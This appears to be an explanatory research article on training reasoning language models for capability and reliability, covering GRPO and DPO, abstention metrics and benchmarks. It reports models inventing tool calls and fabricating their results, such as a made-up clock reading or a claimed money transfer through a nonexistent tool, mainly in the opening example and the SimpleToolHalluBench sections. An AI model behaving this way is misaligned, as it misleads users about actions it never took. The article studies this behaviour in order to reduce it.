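# Training reasoning language models for both capability and reliability

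## How reasoning models are trained, and what capability and reliability mean

Reasoning language models are AI systems that write out intermediate steps before answering or acting. Developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and connect many of them to outside software ("tools") for tasks such as searching the web, reading a database or moving money. The training rewards models for solving problems, which does not by itself determine what they do when they cannot complete a task.

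*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a failure in which a user asks such a model for the current time in Park Forest Village, and the model has no clock or tool that reads one. The model writes a call to a function named `get_current_time`, which it was never given, then makes up a result and reports that time to the user. No program ran, but the user sees what looks like the result of a lookup. The right response was to say that no clock was available.

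Researchers are testing whether one training objective can reward a model both for solving problems and for stopping when it should. The question has become pressing because, as Yin and colleagues report, better reasoning has tended to come with more invented tool calls. Most of the experiments use open models, which anyone can download, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

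### Reasoning steps and tool calls

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) instructed its model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right, not on whether the reasoning was sound. Other models, such as the open Qwen3 series, have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off.

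A model uses a tool by writing a request, which a separate program carries out. In the set-up that Yin and colleagues use, the prompt lists the available tools in JSON schema, a standard format for stating each tool's name and the arguments it takes. To call a tool, the model writes a block such as `{"name": "get_current_time", "arguments": {"place": "Park Forest Village"}}`. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues, making more calls if needed, until it writes a final answer.

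A model processes the tool list, the call and the result as text in one sequence. It can therefore write a well-formed call to a tool that isn't on the list, then write the result itself. Yin and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model to find a restaurant with a tool it did not have. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

Tool hallucination means calling a tool that does not exist or does not fit the task, inventing its arguments, or inventing its output. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) separates errors in selecting a tool from errors in using it. A model makes a selection error when it calls an irrelevant or made-up tool, or calls a tool at the wrong moment, for instance by repeating a call whose result it already has. It makes a usage error when it picks a suitable tool but writes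 a bad call, which may have a broken format, lack a required argument, or include an argument value that the user never supplied.

Invented arguments are harder to catch than broken formats. A program can reject malformed JSON, but an invented user ID looks like any other user ID, and the tool may well accept it. Xu and colleagues use fixed rules to find format errors and a second language model to judge whether the tool suits the task and whether each argument has a basis in the request. A model without a suitable tool should look for another or say that it has none, while a model that lacks an argument can ask the user for it. Xu and colleagues' scheme has no category for invented outputs, which Yin and colleagues do count.

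### From imitation to rewards

All the methods below start from a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on a smaller set of prompts $x$, each with a response $y$ for the model to imitate. Training drives down a quantity called the loss, which for SFT is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

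Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the example response, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The loss shrinks as the example responses become more likely. The model learns to produce whatever the examples contain, whether that is a worked solution, a tool call or "I don't know".

Reinforcement learning does without the example response. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training models after the initial text-prediction stage, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where an automatic check supplies the score. The objective is to maximise

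$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The function $v$ returns a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 in *Tulu 3*) and 0 otherwise. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy. The KL term measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

RLVR works wherever a program can check whether an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic checks for mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic and database lookups for factual questions. These checks reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. For tool use, developers can let the model work in a sandbox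 with functioning tools and score only the outcome of the task. ReCall, a training framework that Yin and colleagues reproduce, takes this approach.

Many of these systems use a binary reward, which gives correct responses one score and all other responses another. A model abstains when it declines to answer or act because it lacks the knowledge, evidence or tool it needs. A binary reward scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Some researchers have added a third reward value for abstentions.

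### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward of 1 tells the training procedure little until there is something to compare it with. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt. The model produces a group of $G$ attempts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), each attempt receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes the attempt's advantage:

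$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, including the reasoning. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger the effect. GRPO also clips the update to limit how much a single step can change the model, and it keeps the KL penalty.

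Suppose a model attempts a factual question eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". With a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation for $k$ correct attempts out of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{12}/8$ here, or about 0.433.

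| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Abstained | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The abstention gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. Changing the reward scale makes no difference. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary reward of +1 and −1, which changes the mean to −0.5 and doubles the standard deviation to 0.866, but the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58.

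If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards produce no update for that prompt. For example, if the check rewards only the correct time, all eight attempts at the clock request score 0 unless one happens to guess correctly. An attempt that says the model has no clock then gains nothing over seven that make up a time. Bay and Yearick describe two variants: Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Neither variant distinguishes an abstention from a wrong answer, because both start from the same rewards.

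### Learning from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no automatic check and no fresh attempts during training. It works from a fixed set of examples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual way to learn from such pairs had been to train a separate reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the language model itself could serve the same objective:

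$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\right], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of a response under the model in training with its probability under the frozen reference model, which is usually the model after SFT. Its logarithm, $h(y)$, starts at zero and rises as the response becomes more likely. Subtracting the rejected response's $h$ from the preferred response's $h$ gives the margin by which training has favoured the preferred response, and $\beta$ scales that margin. As in RLVR, a higher $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the scaled margin into the probability that the preferred response wins the comparison. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages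 the loss over all the pairs.

At the start the margin is 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Each step gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even when the preferred response loses probability, provided the rejected one loses proportionally more.

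For the clock request, $y_w$ could be an admission that no clock is available, and $y_l$ could be the invented call. Developers often use these methods in sequence. *Tulu 3* runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while *DeepSeek-R1* alternates between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could learn a habit, such as inventing tools, at more than one stage.

### Measuring capability and reliability

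Capability is how often a model completes tasks that can be completed with the knowledge and tools it has. Reliability is how far it avoids unsupported answers and tool calls, and abstains when it cannot do the task. For question answering, Wei and colleagues sort every response into one of three bins. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate (their "uncertainty rate") is the share on which it declines to answer. The three add up to 100%. Precision on attempted questions follows by arithmetic:

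$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{accuracy} + \text{hallucination rate}}$$

If a model answers every question on a 100-question test and gets 40 right, its accuracy and precision are both 40%. If a second model gets 36 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 52, its accuracy is 36% and its precision is 75%. Wei and colleagues combine the rates into a truthfulness score, by default accuracy minus hallucination rate, which is −20 for the first model and +24 for the second. The choice of weights determines how heavily the score penalizes wrong answers, and a different choice could reverse the order.

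Precision is misleading on its own, because a model that answers only one question in a hundred and gets it right has a precision of 100%. A high abstention rate is also ambiguous, because some of the abstentions may be over-abstention, which means declining tasks that the model could have completed. To count these, a researcher has to know which tasks the model could have completed. Wei and colleagues sample 256 responses to each training question and treat the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none of them is correct. This test is lenient, since one lucky guess in 256 counts as knowledge.

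Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by writing requests that nobody could fulfil without one particular tool, and then withholding that tool. They define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that a language-model judge flags for inventing a tool, misusing one, or answering when no answer was possible. A response that explained how to look up restaurant reviews by hand counted as correct, so a model can abstain and still be helpful. But a model that abstained on every request would get a perfect score on such a test, so researchers also need solvable tasks to measure capability.

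Xu and colleagues instead calculate the share of tool calls that are hallucinated in each task, then average over tasks, scoring a task with no calls as zero. A model that invents the time without writing a tool call would pass under their rate but fail under the one Yin and colleagues use, so rates from the two papers are not comparable. Xu and colleagues also report a "reliable pass rate", which is the ordinary success rate minus the share of tasks whose apparent success depends on a hallucinated call.

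Refusal on safety grounds is different from abstention, although both can begin with "I can't help with that". A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may know how, whereas a model that abstains when asked the time in Park Forest Village doesn't know the answer. *Tulu 3* measures refusal with its own set of benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down unsafe requests and, in two cases, whether it still complies with harmless requests that look unsafe. A model can do well on all of them and still make up an answer when it doesn't know the time.

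## What a trade-off between capability and reliability is

When researchers train a language model to abstain, its accuracy usually falls, and they often describe the fall as a trade-off between capability and reliability. Accuracy can fall because the model stops making lucky guesses, because it withholds right answers that it can't tell from wrong ones, or because the training damages its ability to solve problems. A model that only stops guessing can still solve the same problems, so a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean a loss of capability.

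### Three reasons accuracy falls

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets on average 62 right (54 + 8) and 38 wrong (6 + 32). If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, it averages 54 right and 6 wrong. Accuracy drops from 62% to 54%, while precision on attempted questions rises from 62% to 90%. Accuracy drops only because the model gives up 8 correct guesses to avoid 32 wrong answers. It has lost no ability, and a user who wanted the guesses back could tell it to answer everything.

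The exchange is that good only if the model's confidence separates the easier questions from the harder ones. Suppose its confidence is the same on all 100. It can still abstain on 40, but it has to pick them at random, which leaves about 37 right answers and 23 wrong ones. It loses 25 right answers, and its precision is still 62%. A model whose confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would abstain on the 38 wrong ones and keep all 62 right ones. The accuracy a model must give up to make fewer errors therefore depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If its confidence separates only the two groups of questions, it still makes 6 errors on the easier ones, and it can remove them only by giving up nine right answers for each wrong one.

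Training can also make a model lose abilities it had. If abstention training left the model in the example with an 80% chance of getting each of the 60 easier questions right, it would get 48 right and 12 wrong, and abstain on the rest. Telling it to answer everything would raise the number right to 56, not 62. Training can also keep a model from gaining an ability, if it pushes the model towards abstaining before the model has learned to solve the problems.

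Published accuracy figures can mix all of these. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on Natural Questions, factual questions that people had typed into Google. With a binary reward, the model got 56.3% right and never abstained. With a three-valued reward, it got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, and abstained on 53.6%. Some of the 21-point gap in accuracy must be lucky guesses that the second model declined to make, but these percentages don't show how much of the gap is lost or missing ability.

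Missing tools are a special case because the model has almost no lucky guesses to lose. In the clock example, no tool call can succeed, and the model can tell from its prompt that it has no clock. If training stops a model from inventing clocks but also makes it worse at tasks for which it has tools, the loss of lucky guesses can't explain the drop. Either the model has become worse at judging whether a tool fits, which is harder when the list includes a tool that almost fits, or the training has damaged something else.

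### Comparing models at equal coverage

Selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, is older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) laid much of its theoretical groundwork, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep neural networks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) draws on both papers to argue for scoring language models the same way.

The model needs a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ for each question $x$, and it answers only when that score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Two quantities describe the result:

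$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(\kappa(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\big(\text{wrong} \mid \kappa(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or one minus precision. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidence score is informative. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The example model gets 62 questions right if it answers all 100. The table shows three points on its curve under different assumptions about its confidence.

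| Coverage | Risk if confidence separates the two groups | Risk if confidence carries no information | Risk if the model recognizes every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 27.5% | 38% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 38% | 0% |

A model that gives up lucky guesses moves along its risk-coverage curve. If it has poor information about whether its own answers are right, the curve is flat, and abstaining reduces risk only a little. If it loses ability, its risk rises at full coverage, where it answers every question.

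The curve also shows why a common comparison is unfair. Researchers often test a model trained for both accuracy and abstention against one trained for accuracy alone, and let the accuracy-trained model answer everything. But a developer can make that model abstain too, by adding a threshold after training. Suppose a jointly trained model answers 60 of the 100 questions and gets 52 right. Compared with the original model answering everything, its precision is higher (87% against 62%) and its accuracy is 10 points lower. With a threshold, the original model also answers 60 questions but gets 54 right, so it does better than the jointly trained model without being retrained.

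A fair test therefore starts by measuring the jointly trained model's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. The researcher then uses separate questions to pick a threshold at which the accuracy-trained model answers the same share. Next, the researcher counts how many test questions each model gets right. With coverage equal, the model with more right answers also has fewer wrong ones, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. It is worth repeating the test at several levels of coverage, because the model that does better at one level can do worse at another.

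If the jointly trained model scores higher, training has improved its answers or its judgement of them. If the models score the same, training has achieved no more than a threshold would. If the jointly trained model scores lower, the researcher can make both models answer every question. A lower score for the jointly trained model on this test suggests that it has lost ability, while an equal score suggests that its confidence has become less informative. This test isn't always reliable, because a model that has learned to abstain may keep abstaining when told to answer.

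The result also depends on where the confidence score comes from. Ravikumar lists several ways to add abstention after training, including setting a threshold on the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities and measuring how closely several sampled answers agree in meaning. Sampling several answers takes more computation, so a joint method that performs no better than this may still use less computation when run.

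### How combined scores can disagree

Many papers compare models at different levels of coverage and combine the results into one number. Let $T$, $F$ and $U$ be the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let $C = T + F$ be coverage. The simplest combined score is $T - F$, Wei and colleagues' default truthfulness score. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. Gao and colleagues use a score called Rely, defined as $(1-U)(1-F) + U\,T$.

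These scores can rank the same two models differently. Of the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct above, the one trained with the three-valued reward scores higher on correct minus wrong and on Rely, but the one trained with the binary reward scores higher on RA-F1, which is calculated from the same percentages.

| Score | Binary reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong | 12.6 | 23.4 |
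| Rely | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| RA-F1 | 56.3 | 47.7 |

Zhang and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The version trained with no reward for abstaining got 55.2% right and abstained on 1.2%. A version trained with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining got 42.6% right and abstained on 44.1%. The version with no abstention reward scores slightly higher on RA-F1 (0.556 against 0.540), but its percentage correct minus percentage wrong is 11.6, compared with 29.3 for the other version.

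The disagreement comes from how sure a model has to be before an extra answer raises its score. Substituting $F = C - T$ and $U = 1 - C$ makes this easier to see:

| Score | Simplified form | An extra answer raises the score if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong | $2T - C$ | 50% |
| RA-F1 | $2T/(1+C)$ | half the current RA-F1 |
| Rely | $T + C(1-C)$ | $2C - 1$ |

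Compared with the binary version of Llama, the three-valued version gave about 54 fewer answers per 100 questions, including about 21 fewer right ones. In effect, it withheld answers that had about a 40% chance of being right. Withholding them raises the score when the break-even point is 50%, but under RA-F1 the break-even point for these models is between 24% and 28%, so withholding them lowers it.

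Under Rely, the break-even point is below zero when a model answers fewer than half the questions, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong raises the score. A model that abstains on every question scores 0, while one that answers half the questions and gets them all wrong scores 0.25.

A developer can set the break-even point directly by choosing a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers and scoring a model by $T - \lambda F$. An answer is then worth giving when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it will be higher for questions about medication than for trivia. When models have equal coverage, every score in the table rises with $T$ alone, so all the scores rank the models the same way, whatever the penalty.

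### Right and wrong answers in deployed models

Much larger models also differ in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions from 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no tools and were told in the prompt that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

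Jackson and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate differently from Wei and colleagues. They divide the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, so their rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score because it gave fewer wrong answers.

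In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, replaced the question set with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, the best score has risen from 4.8 to 54. The table gives results from both versions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, as are Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, the hallucination rates of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, and the scores of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

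| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

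High accuracy and a low hallucination rate still don't reliably go together. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the 2026 leaderboard, but when it fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since it isn't among the top three on correct minus wrong answers. A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of capability, since MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard.

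Each model appears on the leaderboard at only one level of coverage, so these figures don't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon is better at recognizing its errors or just more cautious. Leaving aside partially correct answers, Carbon answered about 64 of every 100 questions and Fable about 90. To match Carbon at the same coverage, Fable would have to withhold 26 of its answers, 17 wrong and 9 right. About a quarter of all Fable's answers are wrong, so its confidence would have to be a fairly good guide to which answers those are.

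Google's models allow a closer comparison because two successive versions had almost the same accuracy. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis measured accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original questions, with overall scores of 16 and 33. The newer model therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, down from 40%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. That improvement came with a loss of about one point of accuracy, but we can't tell from these figures what Google changed in training, and a test of factual recall doesn't measure invented tool calls.

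Artificial Analysis also combines the two measures in its broader Intelligence Index, giving 10% of the weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that abstained on every question would get all 5 points for not hallucinating, slightly more than GPT-5's 2025 results would earn on both parts combined.

### Two proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Two theoretical results appear to show that a capable model has to hallucinate. Both depend on premises that a model can escape by abstaining.

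Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study models trained only to predict text. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch, which nobody could work out from other facts. They assume that each training document states at most one such fact and contains no errors. They also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that the training data gives no strong reason to favour one unseen statement over another.

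The remaining premise is that the model is calibrated as a generator of text. Roughly, when it assigns a certain probability to a group of statements, statements from that group turn up in real documents about that often. Under these premises, and leaving out small statistical terms,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

Here the hallucination rate is the chance that a document written by the model states a falsehood. The share of training documents whose fact appears in no other training document is a good estimate of the chance that the next real document will contain a fact the model has never seen. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model must produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements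 it produces will be false.

The bound doesn't apply to a model that writes "I don't know" in place of an unseen fact, because the model no longer reproduces the frequencies of real text. Such a model can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense, where its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time can report 20% confidence instead of presenting its guess as a fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that later training may be necessary to reduce this kind of hallucination. They also find no statistical reason for text prediction to produce errors about facts that appear often, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Their bound concerns facts that the model never learned, so declining to state them gives up only lucky guesses.

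The second result, the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, does involve arithmetic. Bastounis and colleagues (2024) proved it using the theory of what computers can compute. As Ravikumar explains it, the proof applies to any system that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could implement, provided the system always gives an answer and reasons consistently. Reasoning consistently means that if the system gets a task right, it also gets it right when the task is reworded, for example from "Tell me the time!" to "What is the time?". Such a system will be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic.

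The conclusion no longer follows if the system may abstain. Bastounis and colleagues show that a consistent system that never answers wrongly must implicitly compute what they call an "I don't know" function. They also show that detecting these errors can be strictly harder than solving the original problems. For such problems, the information a model needs to abstain well may be harder to obtain than the answer.

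It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Ravikumar does not apply the theorem to them directly, because he doesn't claim that current models are consistent in the required sense. He also notes that Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that a confidence threshold computes their function. And a system that errs infinitely often need not err frequently, since its errors could be a vanishingly small share of an endless supply of questions.

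## Evidence that reasoning training raises tool hallucination

Yin and colleagues tested directly whether training a language model to reason makes it invent tools more often. When they used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to reason and call tools, the share of requests on which it hallucinated a tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. This is strong evidence that such training can increase tool hallucination, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is responsible, because the same training also made the model much better at using tools. Some newer commercial models do far better on a similar test but still fail on at least one prompt in ten.

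The first version of the paper, from October 2025, described the link between reasoning and tool hallucination as a "causal relationship". The version in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference held in July 2026, mostly says that better reasoning is "systematically associated" with more tool hallucination. But it still lists among its contributions evidence that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning "inherently" has this effect.

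### Requests with no right tool

The benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, starts from 296 tools in an existing safety benchmark for AI agents. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote a request that only that tool could fulfil. The researchers tested each request under two conditions. In the no-tool condition, the system prompt (the developer's instructions before the user's message) lists no tools. In the distractor condition, it lists one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather.

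Yin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to judge which responses were hallucinations. They checked some of these judgments by hand and report that the vast majority matched their own, but they don't give a percentage.

In the published examples of the no-tool condition, the user names the missing tool. One user asks the model to call `transfer_money` to move $500 between two accounts. The model trained with ReCall, the tool-use framework, agrees, writes the call and says it will transfer the money. This condition therefore partly measures whether a model goes along with a user who wrongly believes a tool exists.

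Differences in the system prompt may also contribute to any gap between reasoning models and other models in the distractor condition. Both prompts in that condition included an instruction to call functions "if needed", and neither included the option to decline, but only the prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think first. The no-tool condition is the cleaner comparison because every model got the same prompt, "You are a helpful assistant."

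### Reinforcement learning with and without tools

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, a synthetic dataset of tool-use tasks, using ReCall, which runs GRPO with a reward for each task's outcome. They tested the model every 100 steps, for about 1,200 steps, on separate SynTool tasks and on SimpleToolHalluBench. The average reward on SynTool rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when the model had no tool and from 54.7% to 100% when it had a distractor tool.

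The trained model differs from the original only in the training it received, and the gap is far too large to be chance, so the training caused the rise in tool hallucination. It's harder to say which part of the training was responsible, because the model practised both writing out its reasoning and calling tools, and it may have learned that calling a tool usually helps.

To test whether training with tools caused the rise in hallucination, the researchers ran GRPO on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that involve no tools. Accuracy rose over about 400 steps, and so did hallucination in both conditions. In one test, a user asked the maths-trained model to change the end date of a project timeline, TL_001, when the only available tool adjusted a vehicle's route. The model called that tool and entered TL_001 as the name of the route.

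The effect therefore doesn't require practice with tools. Yin and colleagues conclude that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning gives a model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. But they don't report a comparison run in which a model trained on the same problems without written reasoning. Training on any narrow set of problems that all have answers might weaken a model's habit of declining, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

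### Distilled models and thinking modes

Distillation, like reinforcement learning, can produce a reasoning model, in this case by training a smaller model to imitate the responses of a larger one. Yin and colleagues compared two distilled models with ordinary ones, and two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. The hallucination rate was higher with reasoning in every case.

| Model | Setting | No tool | Distractor |
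|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The distilled models have by far the largest gaps in the no-tool condition, but some of the gap could come from differences other than distillation. The table compares them with Instruct models, which had further training in following instructions and holding conversations. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built the distilled Qwen model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and the distilled Llama model from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's distractor result adds little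 evidence, because the Instruct version already failed on 295 of the 296 requests.

The Qwen3 comparison avoids this problem because the same model answers with thinking on and off, but most of the gaps are small. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, 4.1% and 5.4% correspond to 12 and 16 requests. By a rough calculation that treats the responses as independent, chance alone could produce gaps of about 4 percentage points when the rates are near 7%, and about 8 points when they are near 50%. Three of the four gaps fall within those limits. Still, all four are in the same direction, and comparing the responses request by request could detect smaller effects.

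The only clear gap is for Qwen3-8B with a distractor, where the hallucination rate was 20.6 points higher with thinking on. The system prompts also differ in this condition. If the researchers used the reasoning prompt when thinking was on, as their appendix headings suggest, the prompt's wording may explain some of the increase.

In the no-tool condition, the difference between generations of Qwen is much larger than the effect of thinking. Qwen3-8B with thinking on hallucinated tools on 5.4% of requests, compared with 34.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode.

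### Removing the reasoning step

The published version of the paper adds an experiment meant to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool twice, with the same data, reward function, optimizer and settings. The model called tools directly in one run, while in the other it had to write out its reasoning first, as in the standard ReCall method.

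| Training | No tool | Distractor | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

In the no-tool condition, hallucination rose by 55.4 points with reasoning and by 6.6 points without it, and the smaller rise could be chance. Reinforcement learning on tool tasks alone is therefore not enough to produce the large increase, at least in this model.

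But the run with reasoning also improved far more at the task. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the run without reasoning. The experiment held the training method fixed but not the gain in capability, so its results fit two explanations. Writing out reasoning might itself encourage the model to invent tools. Alternatively, any method that made the model this successful at tool tasks might have made it equally prone to call tools, and reasoning would matter only because it improved performance the most.

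The sizes of the increases slightly favour the first explanation. Hallucination in the no-tool condition rose more than eight times as much in the run with reasoning as in the run without it, while reward rose less than four times as much. That would count against the second explanation if hallucination grew in proportion to reward, but we have no particular reason to expect this. Hallucination might stay low until the model succeeds often enough to rely on tools, and then rise quickly.

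A better comparison would match the two runs on reward. The reasoning run must have passed through a reward of about 0.28 on its way to 0.45, and the researchers tested a saved copy every 100 steps. If the copy with a reward near 0.28 hallucinated far more than 41.4% of the time, the reasoning step would be the more likely cause. If its rate were about the same, the gain in capability would explain the results just as well. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would also help, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

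### Instruction following and general tool use

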